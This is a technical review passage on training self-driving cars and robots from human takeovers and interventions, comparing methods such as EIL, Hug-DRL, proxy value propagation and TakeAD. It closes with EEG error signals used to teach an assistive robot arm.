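With EIL, the car learned to take the corner without collisions after 1,120 steps, of which the supervisor drove 311, or about a minute. HG-DAgger needed only 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the supervisor. EIL's extra feedback therefore didn't make the car safe sooner, but it did make the final steering about 38% less jerky. Recoveries are abrupt, and a policy that learns only from them steers abruptly too. Copying full demonstrations had not produced a collision-free policy after 1,680 steps. In simulation, where a program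 played the supervisor, EIL learned from fewer samples than all the alternatives. The evidence from the physical car is limited because it comes from one corner and one supervisor.

The argument for using the whole drive is stronger than the evidence from this experiment. Spencer and colleagues describe a simple case where learning from recoveries alone can fail. At a fork, the car turns left and reaches a place where the supervisor always takes over and shows the way out. The car can learn to copy the way out perfectly and still turn left every time, because no demonstration covers the fork. EIL avoids this because it marks the driving that led to the takeover as bad.

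Supervisors also differ in how much they tolerate. The researchers varied this threshold in simulation and found that a moderate one worked best. A strict supervisor had to drive more and prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, while a lenient one gave almost no feedback. Inconsistency was a more serious problem. In a simulated racing game, the supervisor was a neural network that often scored similar-looking scenes very differently, and both EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues think a novice supervisor might have the same effect, and they leave learning from several supervisors to future work. Schwager and colleagues note that these methods only perform well when interventions are consistent, though others have found ways to compensate for late interventions.

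### Deciding how far to trust the supervisor

EIL retrains between drives, but other methods update the policy while the person is supervising. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduces one called Hug-DRL. The car also has a hand-written reward for avoiding the road edge and obstacles and for steering smoothly. This reward includes a penalty of 10 at the first step of each takeover but not at later steps, because only the first is clearly a step the supervisor judged harmful.

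The policy $\mu$ learns by minimising

$$L(\mu) = -Q(s, \mu(s)) + I\,\omega\,\bigl(a - \mu(s)\bigr)^2$$

where $I$ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, and $a$ is the supervisor's action. A high $Q$ is good here, unlike in EIL. The first term favours actions that the car itself expects to pay off, and the second pulls the policy towards the supervisor's steering. The strength of that pull is

$$\omega = \lambda^k \left[\max\left(e^{\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu(s))},\, 1\right) - 1\right]$$

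where $k$ is the number of the episode and $\lambda$ is now a decay factor slightly below 1. If the car estimates that the supervisor's action is worth 1 more than its own, the bracket is $e - 1 \approx 1.72$. If the supervisor's action looks no better, the bracket is zero and the policy doesn't copy it. This is meant to protect the car from clumsy supervisors. However, the protection depends on the car's own value estimates, which are least reliable early in training, when the supervisor intervenes most.

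Forty people aged 21 to 34 took part in experiments in a driving simulator, where the program controlled only the steering. In the main comparison, with ten of them, Hug-DRL's episodes lasted 93 steps on average, against 44 for reinforcement learning without a human. Wu and colleagues then tested the trained policies in five new scenarios. Hug-DRL completed every run, while ordinary reinforcement learning completed 84.6%. The percentages fit 26 runs per method, so the gap is probably only four runs. Two older methods that used the same kind of guidance completed 76.9% and 65.3%, which is worse than reinforcement learning without a human. Wu and colleagues suspect that undesirable human actions caused this. If so, takeovers can do harm when the learning method relies too heavily on them.

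To address fatigue, the researchers also compared full-time with part-time supervision. Full-time supervisors watched all 500 episodes of training, while part-time supervisors watched 30 episodes in every 100, with the screens dark in between. Part-time supervisors steered for 14.9% of the steps, compared with 25.0% for full-time supervisors, and reported a lower workload. The difference in the car's reward wasn't statistically significant, but with ten people that doesn't show that the two conditions were equally good. During unguided driving, the reward was 0.16 higher with full-time supervision ($p = 0.064$). Part-time supervision also only works in a simulator, where a crash during the 70 unwatched episodes does no damage.

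Wu and colleagues conclude that supervisors need no particular skill, but their data don't support this well. Cars trained by people who had practised on the simulator had an average reward of −0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.14. For cars trained by people who hadn't practised, the figures were −0.48 and 0.17. The paper gives $p = 0.11$ for this difference. But if each group had ten people and the standard deviations measure variation between people, the difference is nearly four standard errors, which would be highly significant. Having a driving licence made no significant difference, but that comparison involved only five people with a licence and five without.

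### Learning values without a reward

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, did away with the hand-written reward. During a takeover, their program records both the supervisor's action $a_h$ and the action $a_n$ that the car would have taken. It then trains the value network towards 1 for the first and −1 for the second:

$$L_{\text{label}} = \bigl(Q(s,a_h) - 1\bigr)^2 + \bigl(Q(s,a_n) + 1\bigr)^2$$

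A second loss spreads these values to the steps that nobody labelled:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \Bigl(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr)^2$$

This is the standard reinforcement learning update without the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an action that leads to a state where the supervisor's action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier gets about 0.90. The car therefore learns to head for situations where it can predict what the supervisor would do.

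Peng and colleagues tried a scheme similar to giving the car a reward of 1 whenever the supervisor acts and −1 for each overridden action, but the policy learned nothing useful. The car never carries out the overridden action, so the state that would have followed is unknown and the standard update can't use the penalty. Only the reward for takeovers is left, and the car can get the most reward by driving badly all the time so that the supervisor never lets go of the wheel.

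Labelling values directly avoids this problem, but low values don't spread reliably to earlier steps, because the update uses the value of the best action in the next state. Once the network has learned the supervisor's correction, that best action has a value of nearly 1, so the step that led into trouble also gets a high value, whereas EIL would have marked it as bad.

Five students with driving licences and video-game experience supervised simulated cars. Training in the main driving test took 40,000 steps, or about 67 minutes at ten steps per second, and the supervisor drove for 24 of those minutes. Crashes averaged 77 when supervisors used a keyboard, compared with 12 in a single trial with a steering wheel and 21 in one with a gamepad. The results may overstate how well the method works, because Peng and colleagues assume that supervisors stay attentive and always demonstrate good driving.

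Their theoretical analysis shows how much each kind of human error matters. They bound the average rate of unwanted actions during training by

$$\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate at which the supervisor lets an unwanted action pass, $\epsilon$ is the supervisor's own error rate, and $\psi$ is the share of steps they drive. Suppose the supervisor misses bad actions in 1% of steps, makes errors at a rate of 2% and drives 37% of the time. The bound is then 1.74%, of which missed interventions make up more than half. Clumsy driving only counts while the supervisor has the wheel, whereas inattention counts throughout.

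The researchers reduced the strain on supervisors by removing the random noise that reinforcement learning usually adds to a car's actions for exploration. People had found the jittery driving tiring to watch and hard to correct. They rated the final method 4.7 out of 5 for how relaxed they felt, compared with 2.3 for an earlier method called HACO. Even so, no session lasted more than an hour, and participants rested for at least three hours afterwards.

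### A real vehicle on campus roads

All the full-size driving so far was simulated. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, took the method to a real unmanned ground vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University. Their version, H-DSAC, replaces the single value of each action with a bell curve that has a mean $Q$ and a spread $\sigma$. Apart from constants, the loss for a target value $y$ is

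$$\frac{(y - Q)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

The target is 1 for the supervisor's action and −1 for the overridden one. Values spread to other steps through the target

$$y = \gamma\bigl(Z' - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\bigr)$$

where $Z'$ is a value drawn from the curve for the next step, $\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the probability the policy gives to the next action, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the method encourages varied behaviour. When the spread is wide, the same error changes the mean less, so uncertain estimates move more cautiously.

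Both groups also used the MetaDrive driving simulator, but with different scenarios. TD3 and DSAC in the table are standard learning algorithms, trained with a hand-written reward and no human help.

| Tested by | Method | Training steps | Steps driven by supervisor | Crashes in training | Test drives completed | Crashes per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | TD3 | 1,000,000 | none | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
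| Peng and colleagues | Proxy values | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| Li and colleagues | DSAC | 1,000,000 | none | 7,440 | 77% | 0.47 |
| Li and colleagues | Proxy values | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 80% | 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues | H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 83% | 0.31 |

Supervision clearly makes training safer and much shorter, but it doesn't necessarily make the finished car safer. Cars trained with proxy values completed more test drives than cars trained without supervision, but they also crashed more often. H-DSAC seems to correct this, as cars trained with it had less than half as many crashes per test drive as those trained with proxy values. They also completed more drives, but that difference is within the spread of three repetitions.

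On the campus, the vehicle drove for 100,000 steps at ten steps per second. Li and colleagues report this as about two hours, but it comes to nearly two hours and 50 minutes. A supervisor could take over at any time with a button, the wheel or the pedals. Takeovers were frequent for the first 10,000 steps and then declined. They rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle met more pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. By 80,000 steps, it could complete the training route on its own. In later tests, it drove a second route, where it went around an obstacle and through a busy intersection.

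The campus experiment is an important step because the vehicle learned from scratch among real road users. It shows that such training is feasible, but Li and colleagues don't report how many test drives the vehicle made, how many supervisors there were, how long they drove or whether anything went wrong, so it provides little evidence about how safe the training is.

### When the supervisor drives badly

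Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, addressed poor supervision by adding a second source of advice. When a person takes over, their program also computes an action from two standard traffic models, one for following distance and one for lane changes. A set of value networks scores the person's action and the models' action, and the car carries out the person's only if it scores higher by at least a small margin. The learner then raises the value of the chosen action and lowers the value of the action it had proposed itself.

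In simulation, this method had 17 crashes during training with a supervisor who had practised for at least 20 hours, and 35 with one who had practised for less than an hour. HACO had 37 and 166 respectively. Skill still mattered, but a novice with the traffic models did about as well as an experienced supervisor without them. On their own, the traffic models completed only 31% of test drives, often getting stuck behind stationary obstacles, whereas the combined method completed 85%.

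Huang and colleagues argue that the car will do at least as well as the traffic models even if the human feedback deteriorates. Their argument holds only if the value networks score the actions correctly. The models are also used only after a takeover, so they can compensate for a tired supervisor who steers badly but not for one who has stopped watching.

Recent robotics researchers also trust human corrections less. *ROVE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to handle objects, assumes that human interventions vary in quality. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that relies on when people intervene. It gives the learner a negative reward when an intervention begins, so the correction that follows doesn't need to be nearly optimal. Spencer and colleagues had similarly shown in theory that their method can learn from only a record of when someone pressed the emergency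 stop. A supervisor who can spot danger but can't drive well could therefore still be useful.

### Avoiding takeovers without driving well

A learner that receives only penalties for takeovers can avoid them by doing whatever the supervisor will tolerate. Like the simulated cars trained mostly on predicted calm, it may hardly move unless the supervisor also intervenes when it stands still. Low crash counts can hide this problem. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a policy that copied human demonstrations had 0.20 safety violations per test drive, against 0.47 for their own method, but it travelled just 8 metres on average.

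The methods deal with this in different ways. Hug-DRL keeps a hand-written reward, and the car learns to overtake from its supervisors' steering. Peng and colleagues asked supervisors to step in whenever the car drove differently from how they would, including when it dawdled, and judged the trained policies by whether the car reached its destination. EIL trains the car only to drive well enough that the supervisor leaves it alone, so the car learns to meet the supervisor's standards and keeps any bad habits the supervisor overlooks.

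For the same reason, a falling takeover rate is weak evidence that a car is learning. The car may be improving, but the supervisor may also be getting used to its faults or paying less attention. On the Tianjin campus, the vehicle's unaided drives are better evidence than the earlier decline in takeovers. *UniIntervene++* would make the record of human takeovers even harder to interpret. It trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, and keeps human takeover only as a safety backstop. This reduces the supervisor's work, but if the second agent steps in first, the absence of a human takeover no longer shows that the original action was good enough.

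## Takeover records from cars on the road

When a driver takes over from a production car, the car can save a record of what happened for developers to train on later. *Improving While Deployed*, by Yangang Ren, Di Zeng and colleagues, describes a way to learn from 11,162 such records, collected in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some came from ordinary drivers and others from safety testers, so the data mix reactions with something closer to advice. The paper doesn't say how many records came from each group.

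### What the cars recorded

A single network drives these cars. It receives images from seven cameras and distance measurements from laser scanners, and ten times a second it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds. One part of the network, the selection head, scores the paths, and the car follows the best one until the network plans again. When someone takes over, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including the network's plans and the person's driving.

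Navigation problems, such as missing a right turn on the route, accounted for 35.8% of the takeovers, lane changes for 33.5%, and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Many of these drivers were probably in no danger and just wanted to be in a different lane. A takeover can therefore reveal dissatisfaction that wouldn't affect a driver's pulse.

The simplest way to use the records is direct imitation, which trains the network to reproduce the path the car took, whether the human or the system was driving. This helps somewhat but has two weaknesses.

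### Late and unnecessary corrections

The first weakness is that people often correct the car late. Even when the car asks them to take over, drivers vary widely in how long they need to regain control, according to the review by Liang and colleagues. A driver who gets no request must also notice the problem without help. The six-second path recorded from just before a takeover therefore contains the car's mistake followed by the driver's correction. A network that copies this path learns, for example, to keep driving towards a pedestrian and then brake hard.

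The second weakness is that some takeovers are unnecessary. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 2,843 takeovers from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, and warn that drivers sometimes intervene casually when the car has done nothing wrong. Copying such a takeover could teach the car to avoid a good manoeuvre.

Tests by Ren and colleagues suggest that many takeovers don't prevent an accident. The researchers rebuilt 587 takeover scenes in a simulator and let the original network drive without a human. In 416 of the scenes (71%), the network passed the automated checks, which mainly looked for collisions. The drivers may still have had good reasons to step in, such as a missed turn or an uncomfortably small gap. But a learner that treated every takeover as a prevented accident would often be wrong.

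### Moving the correction earlier

To deal with late corrections, the researchers generate copies of the recorded path in which the person reacts sooner. Let $\mathbf{p}(s)$ be the car's recorded position $s$ seconds after a given moment, measured from where it was at that moment. In a copy shifted by $\Delta$ seconds, point number $k$ of the path is

$$\mathbf{q}_k = \mathbf{p}(0.1k + \Delta) - \mathbf{p}(\Delta)$$

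where $k$ runs from 1 to 60. The points are 0.1 seconds apart, so they cover six seconds. The formula skips the first $\Delta$ seconds of the record and moves the rest back to the car's current position. There are five shifts, from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds in steps of 0.5.

Here is a made-up example. A car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) when a pedestrian steps into its path 32 metres ahead. The car doesn't slow down. After two seconds the driver takes over and brakes at 5 m/s², and the car stops two metres short of the pedestrian. The shifted paths look like this:

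| Shift | Braking begins | Car stops after | Gap to pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as recorded) | after 2.0 s | 30.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | after 1.5 s | 25.0 m | 7.0 m |
| 1.0 s | after 1.0 s | 20.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 1.5 s | after 0.5 s | 15.0 m | 17.0 m |
| 2.0 s | immediately | 10.0 m | 22.0 m |
| 2.5 s | before the path starts | 5.6 m | 26.4 m |

A shift of 0.5 or 1.0 seconds would be a clear improvement, but stopping 26 metres away would be unreasonable. The car also can't follow the last path exactly, because the path starts at 7.5 metres per second and the car is travelling at 10. The program still keeps this path because it rejects a shifted path only if the initial speed is off by more than 5 metres per second or the heading by more than 30 degrees. Ren and colleagues treat the paths as proposals to be scored later, so the paths don't all need to be physically exact.

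Shifting works less well for steering, because an earlier turn also starts further back along the road. At 10 metres per second, a two-second shift moves the start of the turn back 20 metres. In two of the paper's four illustrated cases, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some of the shifted paths leave the road.

The program therefore adds the car's own 32 plans and three altered copies of each. It makes each copy by multiplying all the forward distances in a plan by one random factor and all the sideways distances by another. Both factors average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. For example, a forward factor of 0.8 changes a plan that stops after 36 metres, too late for the pedestrian, into one that stops after 28.8 metres. The new path brakes earlier and more gently than the driver did, which no shift can produce. The car's original plan is also a candidate, in case the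 takeover was unnecessary. With the recorded path and the five shifted ones, each moment has 134 candidates.

### Learning which path is better

A second network, the scorer, gives each candidate a score $s$ in view of the surrounding scene. It learns from two losses. The first rewards it for picking the candidate $i^*$ that lies closest to the recorded path:

$$L_{\text{match}} = -\lambda \log \frac{e^{s_{i^*}}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

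The weight $\lambda$ is 1 for normal automated driving and for human driving after a takeover. It drops to 0.1 in the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded driving may be a poor example to follow. The sum leaves out the recorded path, which would otherwise always be the closest match.

The second loss applies only in those six seconds, and it lowers the score of the recorded path, $s_{\text{rec}}$, relative to the alternatives:

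$$L_{\text{takeover}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{rec}} - \tilde{s}}\right), \qquad \tilde{s} = \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is a kind of average score for the $n$ alternatives. In the pedestrian example, if the recorded path has a score of 1 and $\tilde{s}$ is 0, the loss is 1.31. If training lowers the recorded path's score to −1, the loss falls to 0.31.

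This second loss doesn't indicate which alternative is better. The scorer must learn that from the first loss, by generalising from thousands of scenes in which a person or the car slowed down in good time. This is sensible because a takeover is much better evidence that something was wrong than of what the car should have done.

The takeover label is crude, though. A six-second record that starts a tenth of a second before the driver brakes consists almost entirely of the driver's own emergency stop, yet the second loss still lowers its score. Normal automated driving, meanwhile, counts as a good example whenever nobody took over, even if the driver wasn't watching.

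### Replacing the training target

The trained scorer then corrects the records. For each moment $t$ before a takeover at $t_o$, the program replaces the recorded path with the highest-scoring candidate if

$$0 < t_o - t \le 6 \text{ s} \quad \text{and} \quad s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{rec}} > 0.1$$

Everywhere else, the recorded path remains the target. A lead of 0.1 is a fairly low threshold, because under the formula for the first loss, a candidate with that lead is only about 10% more probable than the recorded path.

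Finally, the driving network trains on the corrected records. For each target, it adjusts the closest of its 32 plans and learns to select that plan. Ren and colleagues change only the parts of the network that propose and select paths, and they do not run the scorer in the car, so the updated network needs no extra computing power on the road.

This is offline supervised training on preference signals rather than trial-and-error reinforcement learning, because the car doesn't try out actions during training or receive rewards for their outcomes.

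### Results on 587 reconstructed scenes

The researchers tested the updated network on takeovers kept out of the training data. They used Gaussian splatting, a technique that turns recordings into a three-dimensional scene, to show the network what its sensors would register as it left the recorded path. The evaluation was closed-loop in that sense, but other road users, including pedestrians, repeated their recorded movements regardless of what the test car did. If it braked early, for example, a car behind wouldn't slow down in response.

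The table gives the percentage of scenes each version passed.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Original network | Direct imitation | Planner tuned on the scorer | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9 | 84.9 | 88.2 | **92.7** |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 61.4 | 79.0 | 73.7 | **82.5** |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 36.7 | **51.0** |
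| Junction | 189 | 67.7 | 74.1 | 76.7 | **77.2** |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 42.6 | 63.8 | 70.2 | **72.3** |
| All scenes | 587 | 70.87 | 75.30 | 77.34 | **81.60** |

The full method passed 63 more scenes than the original network and 37 more than direct imitation. When another vehicle cut in, direct imitation passed five fewer scenes than the original network. This small difference could be due to chance, but late or unnecessary corrections could also have caused it.

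The version labelled "Planner tuned on the scorer" adjusts the planner directly to raise the scorer's ratings, without using the corrected records. Ren and colleagues suggest that it did worse because the planner drifts towards paths unlike those the scorer was trained on, where high ratings are less reliable. Its deficit of 25 scenes is also less certain. If the scenes were independent samples, the full method's lead of 4.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. The comparison is probably more precise than that because both versions used the same scenes, but the paper reports only one result for each, with no repeated training runs.

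Success in these tests is also limited, because the paper lists checks for a valid path and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but none for making progress or following the route. Navigation was the most common reason for takeovers, so a car could pass the tests and still annoy its driver in the same way as before.

In one illustrated test, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original network braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit the pedestrian. The updated network braked sooner, at up to 3.8 m/s², slowed almost to a standstill, and then drove on.

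### What each part contributed

Shifting the corrections achieves little without the altered plans. When the researchers removed those plans, the success rate fell from 81.48% to 73.23%, below the rate for direct imitation, though the two sets of valid scenes differed slightly. Adding more altered plans didn't help, as five copies of each plan gave a success rate of 78.62%.

The longest shifts seem to matter most. The network passed 75.25% of scenes with only the half-second shift and 75.93% with shifts up to 1.5 seconds. Adding the shifts of 2.0 and 2.5 seconds raised this to 81.48%, which fits the idea that drivers often react about two seconds too late. However, the researchers compared these settings on the same scenes they used for the main results, so part of the best setting's lead may be due to luck.

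Replacing fewer of the recorded paths worked better. In the last six seconds before a takeover, the full method replaced 34.39% of them and passed 81.39% of scenes. Without the time limit and the required lead of 0.1, it replaced 77.87% and passed 79.36%. The scorer is too imprecise to justify more replacements. On ordinary expert driving, it picked the candidate closest to the expert's path only 12% of the time, and its choices averaged 1.6 metres from that path.

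### Treating the correction as the better answer

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, use takeovers as paired preferences, in which the action taken after the takeover beats the one the car would have taken. For a situation $x$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$L = -\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\log \pi(a_{\text{exp}} \mid x) - \log \pi(a_{\text{car}} \mid x)\bigr] - m\Bigr)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the network gives to an action, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and the margin $m$ are both 0.1. The loss falls as the expert's action becomes more probable and the car's becomes less so. Plain imitation does only the first of these directly.

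The "expert" was a computer program with perfect knowledge of every object in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It took over for two seconds at a time when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed too much from the car's. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 simulated routes, four rounds of training raised the share of routes completed on time and without violations from 25.35% to 40.83%. After one round, the share was 29.82% with imitation alone, 33.18% with preferences alone, and 34.88% with both.

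Paired preferences work when the expert is nearly always right and acts in time. Human drivers often act late or wrongly, and a comparison by Ren and colleagues suggests that this matters. The car passed 76.31% of scenes when they trained their scorer on paired preferences plus the first loss, 77.16% with the first loss alone, and 81.39% with their own takeover loss. The pairs present the late human correction as the better answer, so the scorer learns to prefer it. *CoReVLA* (2025) also trains on preferences from takeovers, but its takeovers come from real people driving in an immersive simulator.

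### Reinforcement learning after a takeover

A takeover can also identify a situation the car should practise. Zhou and colleagues rebuild the scene of the takeover in the CARLA simulator, where the car learns by trial and error. They write the reward by hand, based on speed, progress and avoiding collisions, and don't use the driver's correction.

The main problem is deciding where practice should begin. The program searches the record for the first moment when another road user did something surprising, such as a pedestrian speeding up instead of giving way. A network that learned from the car's past training predicts 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the program counts it as a surprise. If it finds no surprise before the takeover, it classifies the takeover as casual and ignores it.

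Zhou and colleagues report that this filter recognises 92.5% of casual takeovers, but their test cases were 2,400 moments of normal driving that they treated as casual takeovers. The figure therefore measures how rarely the filter raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic, and doesn't show that it can tell a casual takeover from a real objection. The filter would also class a takeover as casual if the driver stepped in because the car missed its turn and nobody nearby was behaving strangely. Navigation was the most common problem in the data from the Chinese production cars.

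During practice, the pedestrian sometimes repeats the recorded dash and sometimes follows a traffic model and may give way. This variety keeps the car from learning to stop for everyone. The researchers trained on at most five of 100 pedestrian scenes and tested on all 100. The car passed 82% of the scenes without a collision and apparently got stuck in the rest. A car that practised only on exact replays passed 55% and crashed in the other 45%. When the researchers picked the starting moment at random, the car passed 49% and got stuck in 39%.

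Practice that began at the moment of the takeover barely improved the car. The mistake had usually happened by then, so little was left to learn. This is good independent evidence for shifting corrections earlier, although starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TakeVLA, a system that combines supervised and reinforcement learning. The car uses a language model that describes what the car is about to do. The same all-knowing program as in *TakeAD* takes over when the car is about to crash, fails to slow down or gets stuck. The system has no correct driving action to learn from for the second before the takeover, because the car was still in control. The researchers instead label that second with a sentence, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", and rely on the model to turn the words into driving.

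The reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In a two-second reconstruction of the scene, the car tries eight responses and receives a reward at each step $\tau$:

$$r_\tau = -d_\tau - 30\,c_\tau$$

where $d_\tau$ is its distance in metres from the program's path and $c_\tau$ is 1 if it overlaps another road user and 0 if not. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, staying one metre off the program's path throughout costs about 6.9, and a single step of overlap after one second costs another 17.7. Responses that beat the average of the eight become more probable. Other road users replay their recorded movements here too.

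Over three rounds, the car's Bench2Drive driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for violations, rose from 84.79 to 89.72 out of 100. Reinforcement learning contributed little of this gain, adding 0.54 points in the first round compared with 2.46 from supervised training. This may be partly because the reward favours staying close to the program's path, which makes much of the practice a form of imitation. The warning sentences had a clearer effect on safety, increasing the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds.

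### Takeovers that come too early

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoG-DAgger* that taking over as early as possible to avoid late corrections can hide the situations from which the car most needs to learn. A supervisor who steps in at the first hint of trouble keeps the car out of dangerous positions, so the records contain few examples of how to get out of one. Spencer and colleagues had seen something similar with strict simulated supervisors.

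Zhong and colleagues also use a program as the supervisor. The program leaves the car alone as long as emergency braking would still prevent the predicted collision. It takes over when braking is no longer enough but another manoeuvre, such as swerving within the permitted lanes, would still work. If it finds no such manoeuvre, it brakes as hard as possible.

They compared several takeover rules on the same recordings of the car's driving, without taking over. A good rule should first trigger in the last two seconds before a collision. In drives that ended in a collision, 82% of their rule's triggers fell within that window, and it caught 65% of the collisions there. For the best alternative, which assumes that everyone continues at the same speed, the figures were 51% and 50%. In drives without a collision, their rule triggered a third to half as often as the alternatives.

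The timing also affected what the car learned. Removing the data collected with this rule lowered the share of Bench2Drive routes driven successfully by 7.7 percentage points, more than removing any other component. But it is still a hypothesis that early takeovers hide critical states. The researchers proposed it after they gave a TakeVLA-style system a supervisor with a wider choice of manoeuvres and the car didn't improve. That system collected about three times as many samples, apparently from less critical moments.

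This finding is compatible with that of Ren and colleagues, who move corrections earlier in the training data. Late takeovers give the car experience of dangerous situations, and the earlier corrections teach it to avoid them. A simulator can safely provide both. On a public road, nobody should ask a driver to wait until braking is no longer enough, so developers have to accept whatever timing drivers choose.

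### Results from real driving

Ren and colleagues trained on records from real roads, but they don't report putting the updated network back into cars. They suggest that manufacturers could send it out as an ordinary software update. They also credit World Engine, another 2026 project, with improvements in road tests. World Engine uses records from fleets of cars to generate dangerous traffic situations for training, so those results don't show how much a car can learn from drivers' corrections. Ren and colleagues cite a *Nature Communications* paper by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Human-guided continual learning for multifaceted improvement of self-driving vehicles* (2026), for the general idea of learning from a deployed car's own experience.

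*DTCCL* (2025) uses takeovers of automated buses to trigger updates that teach the planner to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. It reports 48.6% better overall planning performance than direct retraining in experiments on urban bus routes.

*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes field tests in which an expert took over when necessary and the system retrained between runs. When a moving obstacle cut in from the side, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds, the system gradually learned to steer behind the obstacle instead, with less unnecessary stopping. In this one scenario, the car learned from a person's takeovers and still found a better solution than the person did.

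## Brain responses to errors in assistive arms and stroke therapy

Unlike a takeover, an error-related potential doesn't depend on a working hand. Researchers have therefore tried the signal in robots that could assist people who can't move an arm. These include robotic arms that fetch objects and machines that support a weak limb during exercise, though the experiments closest to therapy are the least complete.

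### Teaching a robot what gestures mean

In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to respond to hand gestures. Users moved their right hand to the left to send the arm left, moved their left hand to the right to send it right, and made a fist to send it forward. A motion sensor reduced each gesture to four numbers, three for the direction of the palm and one for how far the hand was closed. The arm then made one of its three movements, and a decoder searched the user's EEG for an error potential.

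Only the user knows which movement is right in this task, because that depends on what they wanted, whereas the researchers could have computed the reward in the grid games without an observer.

The arm learned with LinUCB, a method for contextual bandits. These are the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which each action earns its reward at once and has no effect on later situations. In the standard form of LinUCB, which Kim and colleagues modified slightly, the robot picks the action

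$$a = \arg\max_a \left[\hat{\theta}_a^\top x + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}\,\right], \qquad \hat{\theta}_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$$

where $x$ holds the numbers that describe the gesture. The first term estimates the reward for action $a$. The second is a bonus for actions the robot has rarely tried with similar gestures, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 2, controls its size. After each movement, the robot updates its record of the action it chose:

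$$A_a \leftarrow A_a + x x^\top, \qquad b_a \leftarrow b_a + r\,x$$

The reward $r$ is 1 if the decoder finds no error and 0 if it finds one.

To see how this works, suppose that a single number, 1, describes the fist. An action with $n$ attempts and $k$ rewards then has a score of

$$\frac{k}{n+1} + \frac{2}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

All three actions start with a score of 2. The robot tries "left", the user notices the mistake, and the score for "left" falls to 1.41. The robot then tries "forward" and gets a reward, so the score for "forward" becomes 1.91. That is still below the 2 for "right", so the robot tries "right" next and gets no reward. From then on "forward" has the highest score, but its bonus shrinks with every attempt. After 18 rewarded attempts its score drops below 1.41, and the robot tries each wrong action once more. So even with perfect feedback, the robot would make four mistakes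 in its first 30 attempts.

### Two readings of each reaction

Because the movements took up to two seconds, Kim and colleagues did not know exactly when a user would notice a mistake. They therefore ran the decoder on two overlapping stretches of EEG, one from 0.1 seconds before the movement began to 0.6 seconds after it began, and the other covering the first 0.7 seconds of the movement. The robot received a reward only if the decoder found no error in either stretch.

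Flagging a movement when either reading detects a mistake catches more mistakes but also raises more false alarms. If each reading caught 80% of mistakes and wrongly flagged 5% of correct movements, and the readings were independent, the pair would catch 96% of mistakes and wrongly flag about 10% of correct movements. The real readings shared most of their data, so the gain was smaller.

The trade suits LinUCB because false alarms usually do less damage than missed mistakes. After ten rewarded attempts at "forward" in the example above, a false alarm on the next attempt makes that action lose only 0.08 points. If the decoder misses the mistake on the second attempt at "left", that action gains 0.33 points, because each reward has more effect when there have been few attempts. In the tests on the real arm, higher decoder sensitivity was strongly correlated with fewer wrong movements ($r =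 -0.90$).

### Results on the simulated and real arm

Seven people used the simulated arm and seven used the real one, including two who used both. They first watched the arm make 360 preset movements, 40 of them wrong, so that the researchers could train a decoder. This took about 24 minutes with the simulated arm and 48 with the real one. The participants then controlled the arm by gesture while it learned from their brain signals in a closed loop.

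| | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Movements per person | 90 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 87% |
| Specificity | 86% | 93% |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the two | 91% | 90% |
| Range of balanced accuracy between people | 84–99% | 73–98% |
| Correct movements | 89.4% | 91.9% |

These results are much better than guessing, which would have produced the right movement a third of the time. In the simulation, the arm also made significantly fewer mistakes in the second half of the session than in the first. However, the sensitivity on the real arm is based on only 34 wrong movements across all seven people. The individual rates imply that the decoder caught about 28 of them, though for two people it caught only about half.

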